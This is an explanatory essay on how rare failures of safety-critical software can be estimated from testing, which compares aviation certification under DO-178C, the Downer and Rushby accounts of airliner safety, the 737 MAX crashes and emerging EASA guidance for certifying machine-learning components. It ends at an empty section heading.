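A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running another 10,000 without failing, but only about one chance in 100,000 of running a billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that tests of a practical length can justify belief in extreme reliability only if the assessor was nearly convinced of it beforehand.

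The conclusion then depends mostly on the prior, which is hard to justify. An assessor may have good grounds for being 90 per cent confident that the software meets its design target, but hardly anyone can justify saying how likely each possible failure rate is. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets the assessor state only the part of the prior that the evidence supports. The assessor then finds the complete prior that agrees with this partial statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion, and updates it with the test results.

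In a hypothetical case, a regulator requires that a reactor's emergency shutdown software fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that it fails on no more than 1 in 100,000, and has no further opinion. The figures are invented, but the formula follows from a theorem reviewed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022).

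The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst rate that this belief allows. It puts the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 10,000, where the software is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch. After *n* demands without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the software meets the requirement is

0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

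With no tests, the assessor's confidence is 90 per cent. After 8,300 clean demands, it is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or 95 per cent. The rule of three would require 30,000 demands, but the comparison is rough because the rule defines confidence differently. To reach 95 per cent, an assessor who began 50 per cent confident would need about 32,700 clean demands, and one who began 10 per cent confident would need about 57,100.

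Good evidence gathered before testing therefore reduces the amount of testing needed, but only up to a point. If the requirement were one failure per billion hours and the assessor were again 90 per cent confident that the true rate was ten times lower, reaching 95 per cent confidence would still take about 830 million hours of testing, less than a fourfold reduction from the amount needed without that prior belief.

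A single failure can also reduce the assessor's confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. The assessor in the example was 90 per cent confident in "1 in 100,000 or less", but never ruled out that the software was fault-free. After one failure, the least favourable prior is one that had put the whole 90 per cent on fault-free software, because such software cannot fail. To avoid losing all confidence this way, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very good but not perfect.

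Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the choice of prior can affect the amount of testing required. They took an earlier calculation that treated all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Under that prior, software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure before an assessor can claim a 99 per cent chance that it will handle the next 46. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the plausibility that this prior gave to failure probabilities below one in a million and below one in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that fits those two values, the software must handle 46,861 demands without a failure. Across the variations they tried, the figure ranged from about 39,000 to 52,000. The smooth shape of the original prior, for which nobody had offered any evidence, had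 therefore reduced the number of tests required by roughly nine-tenths.

These calculations all assume that trials are independent, but real trials often are not. An automated car may drive for weeks in easy conditions, where one success makes the next more likely. Salako and Zhao found that if an assessor has some doubt about independence and too little initial confidence in the software, a long run of successes eventually lowers the assessor's confidence. Early successes suggest that the software is good, but as the run continues, it becomes more likely that the tests have stayed in conditions where even bad software would pass.

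Poor records can mislead even a careful assessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to override an automated car. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not or by missing a danger, and many logs record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it can matter a great deal after one failure. In the paper's example, a monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred. With weaker prior evidence, the assessor who knows the type of failure can never regain that confidence.

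An assessor who doesn't know which type of failure a monitor committed can reach a more favourable verdict than one who does. An assessor who knows that the monitor missed a danger has to consider that a good monitor might almost never do so, which would make the failure strong evidence of a bad one. Without the type, the assessor can attribute the failure to whichever kind a good monitor might commit. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. They also warn that their results hold only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings.

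### The chance of something new

The methods so far estimate how often a system fails. Testers can also estimate how often it will fail in a way they have not yet seen, which is closer to the problem of unlisted failures. They can do this without knowing how many kinds of failure exist. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts how Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

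The reasoning is simple. Take each of the *n* observations in turn and imagine that it had come last. It would have been the first of its kind only if its kind appears exactly once in the whole record. If *f*₁ kinds appear exactly once, then *f*₁ of the *n* observations would have been surprises, so the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is about

*f*₁ / *n*.

Suppose testers run an AI coding assistant through 2,000 sessions, and 100 of them contain a failure. Three kinds of failure occur 40, 25 and 15 times. Four other kinds occur twice each, and twelve occur once. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of sessions. Here that is 12 / 2,000, so the next session has about a 0.6 per cent chance of a failure unlike any of the 19 kinds on record. Over the next 1,000 sessions, the testers should expect up to about six new kinds.

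*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on many generated inputs to find errors. Fuzzing may run for a long time without exposing an error, and an estimate based on kinds of error would then be zero. Böhme instead counts kinds of program behaviour, which he treats like species in ecology. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that an error nobody has seen would be a new species, so the chance of discovering a new species is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. That limit applies to inputs from the fuzzer, which may be very different from those of users.

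For AI agents, testers can use tasks like those that users set. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) also address a problem with the simple formula. A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop when it is low by chance. In their method, an imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is already below a chosen threshold. The gambler wins a little whenever a session reveals no new kind of failure and loses when it does. While the chance is still above the threshold, the odds are against the gambler, who then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. The developer can therefore stop once the stake has grown 20-fold, however often anyone has looked at the results.

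A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds. At the start, a session had about a 15 per cent chance of producing a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance had fallen below 10 per cent. With a cheaper automatic labeller and occasional checks, only 896 sessions needed a reliable label, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943. Both totals are for a 10 per cent threshold, which is far above the rates that aviation demands.

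The answer also depends on how finely testers divide situations into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies Good-Turing reasoning to motion sensors that recognise what their wearer is doing. One set of recordings contained 14 activities, such as walking. Subdividing each activity by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement turned the 14 kinds into 78. With still finer divisions, the paper estimates that about 95 per cent of real use would fall in situations with fewer than five examples. A tester who uses broader categories will therefore get a more reassuring figure from the same recordings.

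The estimate does not measure severity, however the failures are categorized. In the coding example, it would be 0.6 per cent whether the twelve failures that occurred once were badly formatted comments or deleted databases. It also gives only a combined probability for all the unseen kinds of failure. If one of those kinds destroyed a customer's records once in a million sessions, it would make up one six-thousandth of the 0.6 per cent, and the testers could not tell whether it was there. If customers ran a million sessions a day, it would happen about once a day.

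Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation by how much harm a failure there would do, but nobody can assign a weight to a situation that no one has thought of. Li and colleagues accept that sampling cannot put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited damage.

### When use differs from the tests

These methods all assume that the tests are random draws from the conditions in which people will use the system. De Havilland's fatigue test of the Comet violated this assumption because an earlier strength test had toughened the specimen.

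*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of an automated car whose test data contain very little snow. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is snowy and the testers draw 1,000 scenes at random. The chance that they draw no snowy scenes is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the car handles all 1,000 scenes correctly, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on its overall failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For a driver who lives where it always snows, the true rate could be as high as 100 per cent.

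Cleverer analysis of the same tests cannot repair this. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the risk from *m* random tests, there are systems for which the average error is at least

(δ*L* / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Here ε is the share of tests in which the dangerous condition occurs, δ is its share in real use, and *L* is how much more often the system fails when the condition is present. For a car that always fails in snow, never fails otherwise and encounters snow on every trip, the example gives an error of at least 23 percentage points. The theorem concerns the worst case, in which a safe car and a dangerous one behave identically until it snows. Most cars would probably show some weakness in rain or slush first, but testers cannot count on that.

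If testers know how use will differ from testing, they can correct for it, for example by testing more in snow or giving the few snowy tests more weight. Li and colleagues extend their method in this way, provided the testers know how much more common each type of task will be in use than in testing. The correction works only for differences that somebody has identified, so the problem of the incomplete list remains.

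A modern AI model may also have seen the test questions during training, so good answers may reflect memory and reveal little about how the model will handle new questions. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) proves that an evaluator can then measure performance from the test answers alone only if a fairly small set of cases accounts for nearly everything the model will meet, so that the test can cover almost all of those cases. But people use general-purpose models precisely because the range of possible requests is so large.

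### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI systems by statistical testing. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then have to show, by a standard procedure that needs no access to the model's internals, that the system's failure probability is below that limit. The authority would have to decide openly how much risk is tolerable, which laws such as the European Union's AI Act leave vague. Anyone could repeat the test.

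The paper's example is a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. It adopts aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and describes the steps, but reports no measurements from a real system. The procedure starts with images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian. It adds many small random disturbances to each image, such as glare or sensor noise, and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each image's scores and uses it to estimate the probability of a mistake. Finally, it averages these probabilities over the images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula.

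Levy and Perl note that a developer can use this formula to work out in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires. They don't give the number. For a margin of error *t* at 99 per cent confidence, the formula requires

*n* ≥ ln(100) / (2*t*²).

With *t* = 10⁻⁹, this is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer more than 70,000 years to process at a million images a second. The real requirement is stricter, because the limit is per hour and a camera takes thousands of images an hour.

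The bell curve can estimate the probability of mistakes that never occurred in the tests without requiring such numbers, but only if it fits well beyond the observed scores. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of a few thousand scores will contain almost nothing beyond four. The developer can check the fit where there are scores but has to assume it elsewhere. The extrapolation for program A1 relied on the same kind of assumption. Levy and Perl cite a check on a language model in which the method estimated the chance of a correct response at 94.44 per cent, compared with 94.61 per cent from exact counting. The agreement is good for ordinary purposes, but the difference is more than a million times the proposed limit.

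The procedure starts with images that the system got right and measures how well those correct answers hold up under the disturbances that somebody chose to include. It does not measure how often the system misses pedestrians, because it excludes any pedestrian whom the system fails to recognise even in a clear picture. The proposed total risk is a sum over the chosen conditions, each weighted by how often it occurs. Like the calculation for airliners, the sum leaves out any condition that nobody listed.

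Levy and Perl acknowledge much of this. They warn that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system, and that a material change in the surroundings would immediately invalidate the certified rate. They suggest a run-time monitor, a separate function that switches the system to a safe fallback when conditions leave the certified range. The monitor would have to recognise heavy snow or a scratched lens while the car was moving, and its own failure rate would need evidence too.

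## Why are airliners so reliable when their reliability could not be measured in advance?

Airliners have turned out to be safer than any test programme could have shown before they carried passengers. Regulators approved them partly on calculations that each of the worst failures would happen no more than about once per billion flight hours, and crashes from technical causes have been roughly as rare as those calculations imply. John Downer, who studies technology and regulation at the University of Bristol, attributes this safety record to long experience with a design that changes slowly. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains the software's reliability differently, arguing that careful development makes it likely that a program contains no dangerous fault at all.

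### What manufacturers have to show

Aviation rules sort failure conditions by severity and require more severe conditions to be less likely. For each catastrophic condition, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, the manufacturer must show that it is extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause it. Where hazard analysis shows too much risk, engineers add backups or other protection.

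Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, traces the one-in-a-billion limit to the record of earlier aircraft, in which system failures caused about one serious accident per 10 million hours. Fleets have grown a great deal since then. The Airbus A320 family alone had flown about 100 million hours by the time Rushby wrote *Explaining Software Certification*. If all 100 of the assumed catastrophic conditions occurred exactly at the limit, a fleet with that many hours would suffer

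10⁸ × 100 × 10⁻⁹ = 10

catastrophic failures. Each condition taken alone would have about one chance in ten of occurring, which might just count as extremely improbable under the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), but passengers are exposed to all of them.

For a pump or a switch, engineers can estimate a failure rate from experience. Software doesn't wear out, and it fails whenever it meets circumstances that trigger one of its faults. Engineers therefore assign each program an assurance level according to the worst failure it could cause, and the level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. The evidence is set out in DO-178C, a guideline that industry and regulators drew up together and issued in 2012:

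| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 |

Most of the objectives concern how people develop and check the software. Developers must document the requirements, trace them to the code, review the work and test it. People outside the development team must do some of the checks. No objective requires a measured failure rate.

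Level A requires tests to show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. If a program opens a valve when a tank is low and a pump is running, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the valve opens. Testers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they also find code that no requirement calls for. These tests are useful, but nobody has shown why two more objectives should make software a hundred times less likely to fail. According to Rushby's *Scientific Certification*, the reasoning behind such standards is that developers who cannot demonstrate how well they have done will "show how hard we've tried".

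*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), an assessment of the standard's previous edition, noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of one carrying passengers to software failure. But no published data showed which of the standard's objectives were responsible for this good safety record. One analysis of aircraft code found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. Daniels feared that the industry might drop an expensive objective that turned out to matter.

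### Downer's argument

Downer (2017) begins *The Aviation Paradox* by pointing out that nothing can be tested for a billion hours. Manufacturers instead test parts and combine the results in a model. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and an independent, equally reliable backup, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. Engineers then need to test only for the 1 in 10,000 figure.

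His next premise is that tests and models never match real flight perfectly, and that nobody can list every difference that might matter. To test whether an engine can survive a bird strike, for example, engineers fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still disagree about the right species, number and speed. Models have similar weaknesses. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying into volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after descending out of the cloud.

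Some historians of engineering think that philosophers worry too much about such gaps. Edward Constant wrote that "most of our stuff works most of the time." Downer accepts this for most technology, but a claim that a failure will happen less than once in a billion hours leaves almost no room for error. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that an analysis has overlooked a fault that would cause a crash every 100,000 hours. That possibility alone adds an expected 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

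Downer concludes that tests and models cannot justify the reliability figures that regulators accept, yet the service record is consistent with those figures. He cites a 1998 calculation that a traveller could take a random airline flight every day for 19,000 years before the chance of dying in a crash passed one half. That is a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight.

That record is better evidence for the total rate of crashes from system failures than for the rates of the individual failure conditions in the calculation. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate 30 million hours in ten years. If no system failure causes a crash in that time, the rule of three shows that such crashes occur less than once per 10 million hours. The same fleet would need a thousand years to show that a single failure condition occurs less than once per billion hours.

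Downer argues that regulators, whatever their paperwork implies, rely mostly on how earlier aircraft have performed. They check that the changes in a new model will not make it less reliable, then assume it will be about as reliable as its predecessors. This works because manufacturers change little at a time. Electronic flight controls and composite materials promised large savings in weight, but manufacturers waited to adopt them until military aircraft had used them for decades.

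A stable design also makes accidents worth studying closely. Rare failures appear only after many hours of flying, and the lessons tend to be very specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air. Such a lesson is of little use if the next aircraft is built differently. By studying accidents, engineers also learn about failures that nobody had listed, though only after they happen.

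The main published challenge to this account is about how stable the designs are. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi studied Boeing's 787 and found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only confirms how cautious the industry is. His reply makes the theory harder to test, because an aircraft can count as stable even when its own engineers think otherwise. However, the 787 also offers him some support, because its batteries, which were also new to airliners, malfunctioned far more often than their manufacturer had predicted.

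### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that abandoned the usual design. It cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as today's airliners, and needed a different wing, heat-resistant alloys and unusual landing gear. Only 14 entered service. In July 2000, a strip of titanium on a Paris runway started a chain of failures that destroyed one of them and killed 113 people, as Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* recounts.

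Downer considers Concorde at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. People often remember it as safe because it crashed only once in 27 years, but it made only about 50,000 flights in that time. Downer points out that its engines shared housings, which the rules forbid on other airliners, and that this contributed to the accident. He thinks regulators should have refused to certify it.

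One crash in fifty thousand flights is compatible, with 95 per cent confidence, with a crash rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. Even the lowest of these rates is higher than 1 in 10 million, so the comparison supports Downer, but it can't show how much of the difference was due to novelty. Had there been no crashes, the same number of flights would still have supported an upper limit no lower than about 1 in 17,000.

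Nuclear regulators also rely on calculations built from tests and models, and they have far less operating experience to check those calculations against. About 400 commercial reactors were operating in early 2011. If all of them had run since the mid-1950s without an accident, they would have accumulated about 200 million hours, one-fifteenth of the 3 billion needed to support a claim of one failure per billion hours.

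Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. They come in several basic types, each with successive generations, and builders adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that one could learn little about other plants from the accidents because the designs were different. Downer replies that, if so, one can learn equally little from those plants' years without accidents. Estimates he cites put the actual rate of serious accidents between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600 reactor-years.

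If reactors were built to be identical, experience with one would apply more to the others, but a thousand of them would still take more than 340 years to accumulate 3 billion hours of operation. Downer therefore wants governments to plan for meltdowns, for instance when deciding how many reactors to put on one site, instead of relying on calculations that rule them out.

### Rushby's argument from possible perfection

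Rushby's explanation starts from the idea of perfect software, which Bev Littlewood and others had developed. They call software perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. This is stronger than correctness, because software can meet its requirements exactly and still fail if the requirements are wrong.

Rushby gives the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. The aircraft had two fuel computers, each with a backup, and the system was supposed to give control to the healthier one. Instead, it chose one that could no longer send commands. The backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. Two engines ran short of fuel and lost power, and the crew diverted to Amsterdam.

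No assessor can be certain that software is perfect, but good development might justify a high probability that it is. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, call this fault-freeness and put it into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a program has no critical fault, and *q* the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The chance that it gets through *n* flights without a critical failure is

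*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as the flights add up, but the first does not. An assessor who is 99 per cent confident that the software has no critical fault can therefore conclude, without measuring a failure rate of one in a billion, that there is at least a 99 per cent chance it will never fail critically, even over a billion flights.

That leaves the 1 per cent chance of a fault, which might appear on every flight. Flight tests would reveal a fault that common. A rarer one could escape the tests, but a new type begins with perhaps ten aircraft and makes only about 10,000 flights in its first six months. If those flights go well, the regulator has grounds for confidence in the next period, when more aircraft will be flying. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

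Consider an assessor who begins 99 per cent confident that the system has no critical faults. If the first 10,000 flights pass without a critical failure, the formula puts the chance of one in the next 10,000 at no more than about 0.25 per cent, whatever the value of *q*. The chance is low because a common fault would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one will probably stay hidden for a while longer. The same limit applies to the next 100 million flights after 100 million without a failure. Without the assessor's initial confidence, the failure-free record alone would put the chance at about 50 per cent.

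Early passengers bear most of the remaining risk. After 1,000 test flights, the chance of a critical software failure in the first 10,000 passenger flights could be as high as 0.7 per cent, or an average of about 1 in 1.4 million per flight. Rushby reports hearing certifiers say they would wait a while before flying on a new type of aircraft.

The argument's weak point is that nobody has measured *p*. Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw. They also suggested counting the systems in service that had never failed that way. In his 2011 paper, Rushby guessed from known incidents and the amount of flight testing that perhaps 1 Level A program in 10,000 is imperfect, which would be more than good enough for the argument. He also found that nearly all flight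 software failures came from bad requirements, whereas DO-178C is mainly about making the code match the requirements.

### What evidence would separate the two explanations

Downer and Rushby agree on much. Rushby credits some of aviation's record to thorough accident investigation, experienced companies and slow change, and he concedes that standards suit stable fields better than novel problems. He also addresses only the software, while Downer addresses the whole aircraft.

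If rigorous development is the main reason airliners are reliable, then when a company new to aviation follows DO-178C rigorously to build a function no airliner has had before, its software should contain about as few critical faults as software for familiar functions. If experience matters most, it should contain many more. A fair comparison would need many programs of each kind and a record of their faults in service, including those that caused no accident, but companies rarely publish such records.

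Daniels proposed an experiment that could at least test whether the assurance levels matter. One team would check an existing open-source program to Level D, and another would check the same program to Level C, then B, then A. Researchers would record the number of defects found and the work required at each step. If checking to the higher levels found hardly any additional dangerous defects, the extra objectives probably wouldn't raise *p* by much.

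Pilots may deserve part of the credit. In 2005, a software error allowed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 to use data from a failed accelerometer, and the aircraft made manoeuvres nobody had commanded, according to New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B*. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that airliners have relied on automation less than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails.

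### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and the MAX was a new version with larger engines mounted further forward. The engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed, but assumed that if it activated by mistake, they would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. Boeing therefore rated this failure as less than catastrophic, so the ban on single failures, which covers only catastrophic ones, did not apply.

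On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX less than three months old crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 (Daniels 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots were also dealing with other warnings.

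World of Aviation reported that after the second crash, Boeing's chief executive assured employees that the MAX had "completed hundreds of thousands of flights safely". If the number was 500,000, the MAX had crashed once per 250,000 flights, about 40 times the rate implied by Downer's 19,000-year traveller. Even with no crashes, 500,000 flights would have been enough only to put an upper limit of about 1 in 170,000 flights on the crash rate.

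The 737 MAX case partly supports Downer, because the failure arose in a new function that the long record of older 737s did not cover. But it also shows a danger in relying on stable designs, because the MAX resembled an aircraft with half a century of service and its novelty was less obvious than Concorde's. Downer accepts in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification". Somebody has to judge which changes matter, and a manufacturer has a financial interest in that judgment.

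Learning from accidents also failed at first. After the Jakarta crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to respond and left the MAX in service while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months later. Rushby's formula would have justified more caution, because one critical failure proves that the software is imperfect and removes from the formula the term that does not shrink. Even a repair should not restore confidence immediately. Salako and Muhammad explain that earlier work by Littlewood and David Wright found it more cautious to keep counting the old failure and assume the repair made no difference.

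MCAS is a problem for Rushby's account because the software did what its requirements specified. According to an analysis by Daniels and a colleague, those requirements called for full nose-down trim after a sensor failure. More evidence that the code matched them would not have helped. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, objects that blaming the requirements leaves out the management decisions that led to them. The two points are compatible but call for different remedies. Better analysis might have caught the dangerous requirement, while challenging the assumption about pilots required someone with enough independence to do so.

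The FAA had long delegated much of its checking to engineers employed by the manufacturers. Rushby saw advantages in this, since these engineers know the systems well and the FAA could not provide enough staff. Stubblefield (2026), in *Boeing 737 Max*, attributes such arrangements to regulators' limited resources and to innovation that moves faster than their expertise.

Regulators kept the MAX grounded for nearly two years. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event and never overpowers the pilot. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The law also gave the FAA more control over the company staff who check designs on its behalf, and required a review of the FAA's assumptions about pilots. The FAA's *System Safety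 Assessments* (2024) set common criteria for analysing systems, including flight controls. These changes make it harder to hide a doubtful assumption, but somebody must still recognise that it is doubtful.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX as it climbed out of Portland. The bolts that should have held the panel were missing. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside it were empty. Downer does not class this as an epistemic accident, or what he now calls a "rational accident", because manufacturers have long known how to secure bolts. He warns against drawing large conclusions from one event, but sees it as a sign that Boeing's culture had deteriorated. He describes the MAX crashes as avoidable too.

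This may be right, but if good safety records show that a company has the right culture and bad ones show that it has lost it, no record could count against his theory. To test it, researchers would have to assess companies' practices before accidents happen, for example by tracking how readily they delay a new technology or publish their own mistakes.

### What learning from service requires

To know its reliability the way aviation does, an industry needs many nearly identical systems in use for a long time. It also has to keep its designs stable, which can mean putting off profitable improvements for years. Investigators need access to wreckage and records, and people have to be willing to talk to them. Rushby warns that some countries have begun to treat accidents as crimes, which threatens this openness.

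The industry must also tolerate some losses early on. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a million flights takes about 3 million flights without a failure. A system that fails exactly once in a million flights would average three failures over those 3 million. The public accepted such losses while the industry was learning, as it did after the Comet crashes, but it may not accept them from a technology whose first serious failure could kill many thousands.

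Airlines can learn some of the same lessons from near misses as from fatal accidents. In a review of Carl Macrae's book on how airlines study near misses, Downer thinks hospitals and reactor control rooms could make more use of the practice. Studying near misses works only if a problem gives some warning before it kills anyone and the people who notice are willing to report it.

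## How do aviation regulators propose to certify machine learning?

Downer's and Rushby's explanations of why airliners are reliable offer little reassurance about machine learning. Downer credits long experience with designs that change slowly, but aviation has little experience with learned systems. Rushby credits careful development, in which people check a program against its requirements, but nobody can check a trained model line by line. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA both accept that they need other kinds of evidence. Both would start with modest functions that assist a person, and rely on a written description of the conditions in which the model will operate.

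### Where tracing breaks down

Under DO-178C, the guideline for conventional flight software, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it. In an ordinary collision-avoidance program, one line might forbid a climb when another aircraft is directly above. A reviewer can trace that line to its requirement, and a tester can check what the program does with and without an aircraft above.

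A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through further layers of similar sums. Developers choose the layout, but a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers match a large set of examples. If the network has learned not to climb towards another aircraft, thousands of weights contribute to that rule and also affect the rest of its advice, so no single weight can be traced to a requirement.

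Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that test coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, also stops being useful. Every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100 per cent. Behaviour that no requirement calls for also has no separate code in a neural network, so testers can no longer use coverage to find it.

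Developers can often specify what the whole function should do. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting an international standard for learned systems, places the difficulty at the lowest level of the design, which a machine produces and people cannot directly understand. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning concludes that safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

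### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements and work on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA set out the objectives in a concept paper and published the second issue in March 2024. It calls these objectives a first usable set rather than definitive guidance, but it can apply them to individual projects.

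Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from the system's requirements to its code and back up through successive tests. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W.

The applicant first describes the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the whole system must work, and then the part of that domain the learned component must handle. For a camera system that finds runways, the description might give ranges for distance, approach angle, daylight and visibility.

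This description determines what data the applicant needs. If the domain includes dusk, the developers need dusk pictures with the runway correctly marked. The applicant sets requirements for the accuracy, labelling and completeness of the data, then checks the data against them. Developers divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set for judging the final one. They must also keep records that connect each version of the model to its data and training run, so that an engineer investigating an error can look for its source.

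The model is trained on the ground and does not change once it is in use. EASA prefers evidence about this fixed model to evidence about the software that trained it. An applicant who wants credit for a reliable training process must also qualify the training tools.

The applicant must then verify that the model generalises and is robust. A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data from the domain as on its training data, and EASA wants a numerical limit on the difference. The research project MLEAP has looked for practical ways to establish such limits. A robust model does not make large errors because of adverse conditions or small disturbances such as sensor noise. Developers check both properties on data not used for training.

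Next, the developers convert the model to run on an aircraft's computers, which are much smaller than the powerful ones used for training. The conversion can subtly change the model's answers, so the developers must show that it has not made them worse.

After approval, the operator records data from the system and the manufacturer looks for signs of trouble. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, misuse, unexpected behaviour and data drift (a gradual form of distribution shift). Engineers and crews must also be able to understand the model's outputs well enough to do their jobs. If nobody can fully explain the model's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

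EASA also restricts where applicants may use learned components. It sorts applications into Level 1, in which AI assists a person; Level 2, in which AI cooperates with a person and may act under their oversight; and Level 3, advanced automation with little or no human intervention while it operates. The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and will not accept learned components at software assurance levels A or B, which apply to software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

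Excluding levels A and B brings the targets closer to what testing can show. The limits for Level C and Level D effects are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per flight hour. If each test counted as one independent hour of flight, the rule of three would require about 300,000 tests without a failure for Level C and 3,000 for Level D, compared with 3 billion for Level A. This is only a comparison of scale, and it holds only if the tests resemble real flights, which depends on how well the applicant has described the domain.

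### What the regulators have adopted

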